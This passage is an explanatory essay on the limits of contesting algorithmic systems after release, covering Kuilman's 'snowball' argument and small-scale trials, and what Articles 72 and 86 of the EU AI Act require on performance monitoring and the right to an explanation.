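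Contestation also comes too late for the first people harmed. This is tolerable when the harm is a parking fine that the city can refund, but not when a driver has already reached the fire. Kuilman and colleagues point out that conflicts can also come up in discussions with stakeholders before release, as they did between Amsterdam and its Participation Council. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying a technology on a small scale first. Neither measure would reliably have exposed the wildfire problem. A short trial in a month without fires, for example, would have gone well.

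A system may be hard to change by the time people object to it. Kuilman compares a technology's spread to a snowball that grows as it rolls, because policies and institutions form around the technology and make it seem legitimate. People may then stop objecting at all, as with cars, which they come to see as a fact rather than something open to debate.

One of his remedies is to limit how many people may use a platform, which keeps alternatives available and reduces the number of people an omission can harm. This suits some systems better than others. A navigation app with few users has worse traffic data, and a benefits office can't turn away applicants, though it can start with one district and keep its old procedure elsewhere.

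Kuilman and colleagues report no trial of their procedure. Amsterdam corrected an omission in the design of its parking cars after deployment, but one success doesn't show how often objections lead to better designs. Researchers could find out by following a few hundred complaints at several organisations and recording how many reached a designer, how many led to a change and how long that took. They would also have to check whether the changes harmed anyone else.

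### What EU law requires

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, Article 72 has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The law firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 September 2027 as the European Commission's deadline for publishing guidance and a voluntary template for the plans.

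Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system from the Act's list of sensitive uses, other than critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. If a person thinks the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must clearly explain the system's role and the decision's main elements, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. AlgoSoc notes that this right applies only where other EU law, such as the data protection rules on automated decisions, doesn't already provide one.

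The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 itself doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider anything. Under Article 72, a provider could include complaints in its data, but it has to correct the system only if the system no longer meets the Act's requirements. A tenant might rightly object that the repairs software ignores damp in a baby's room, and the provider could reply that the software still complies.
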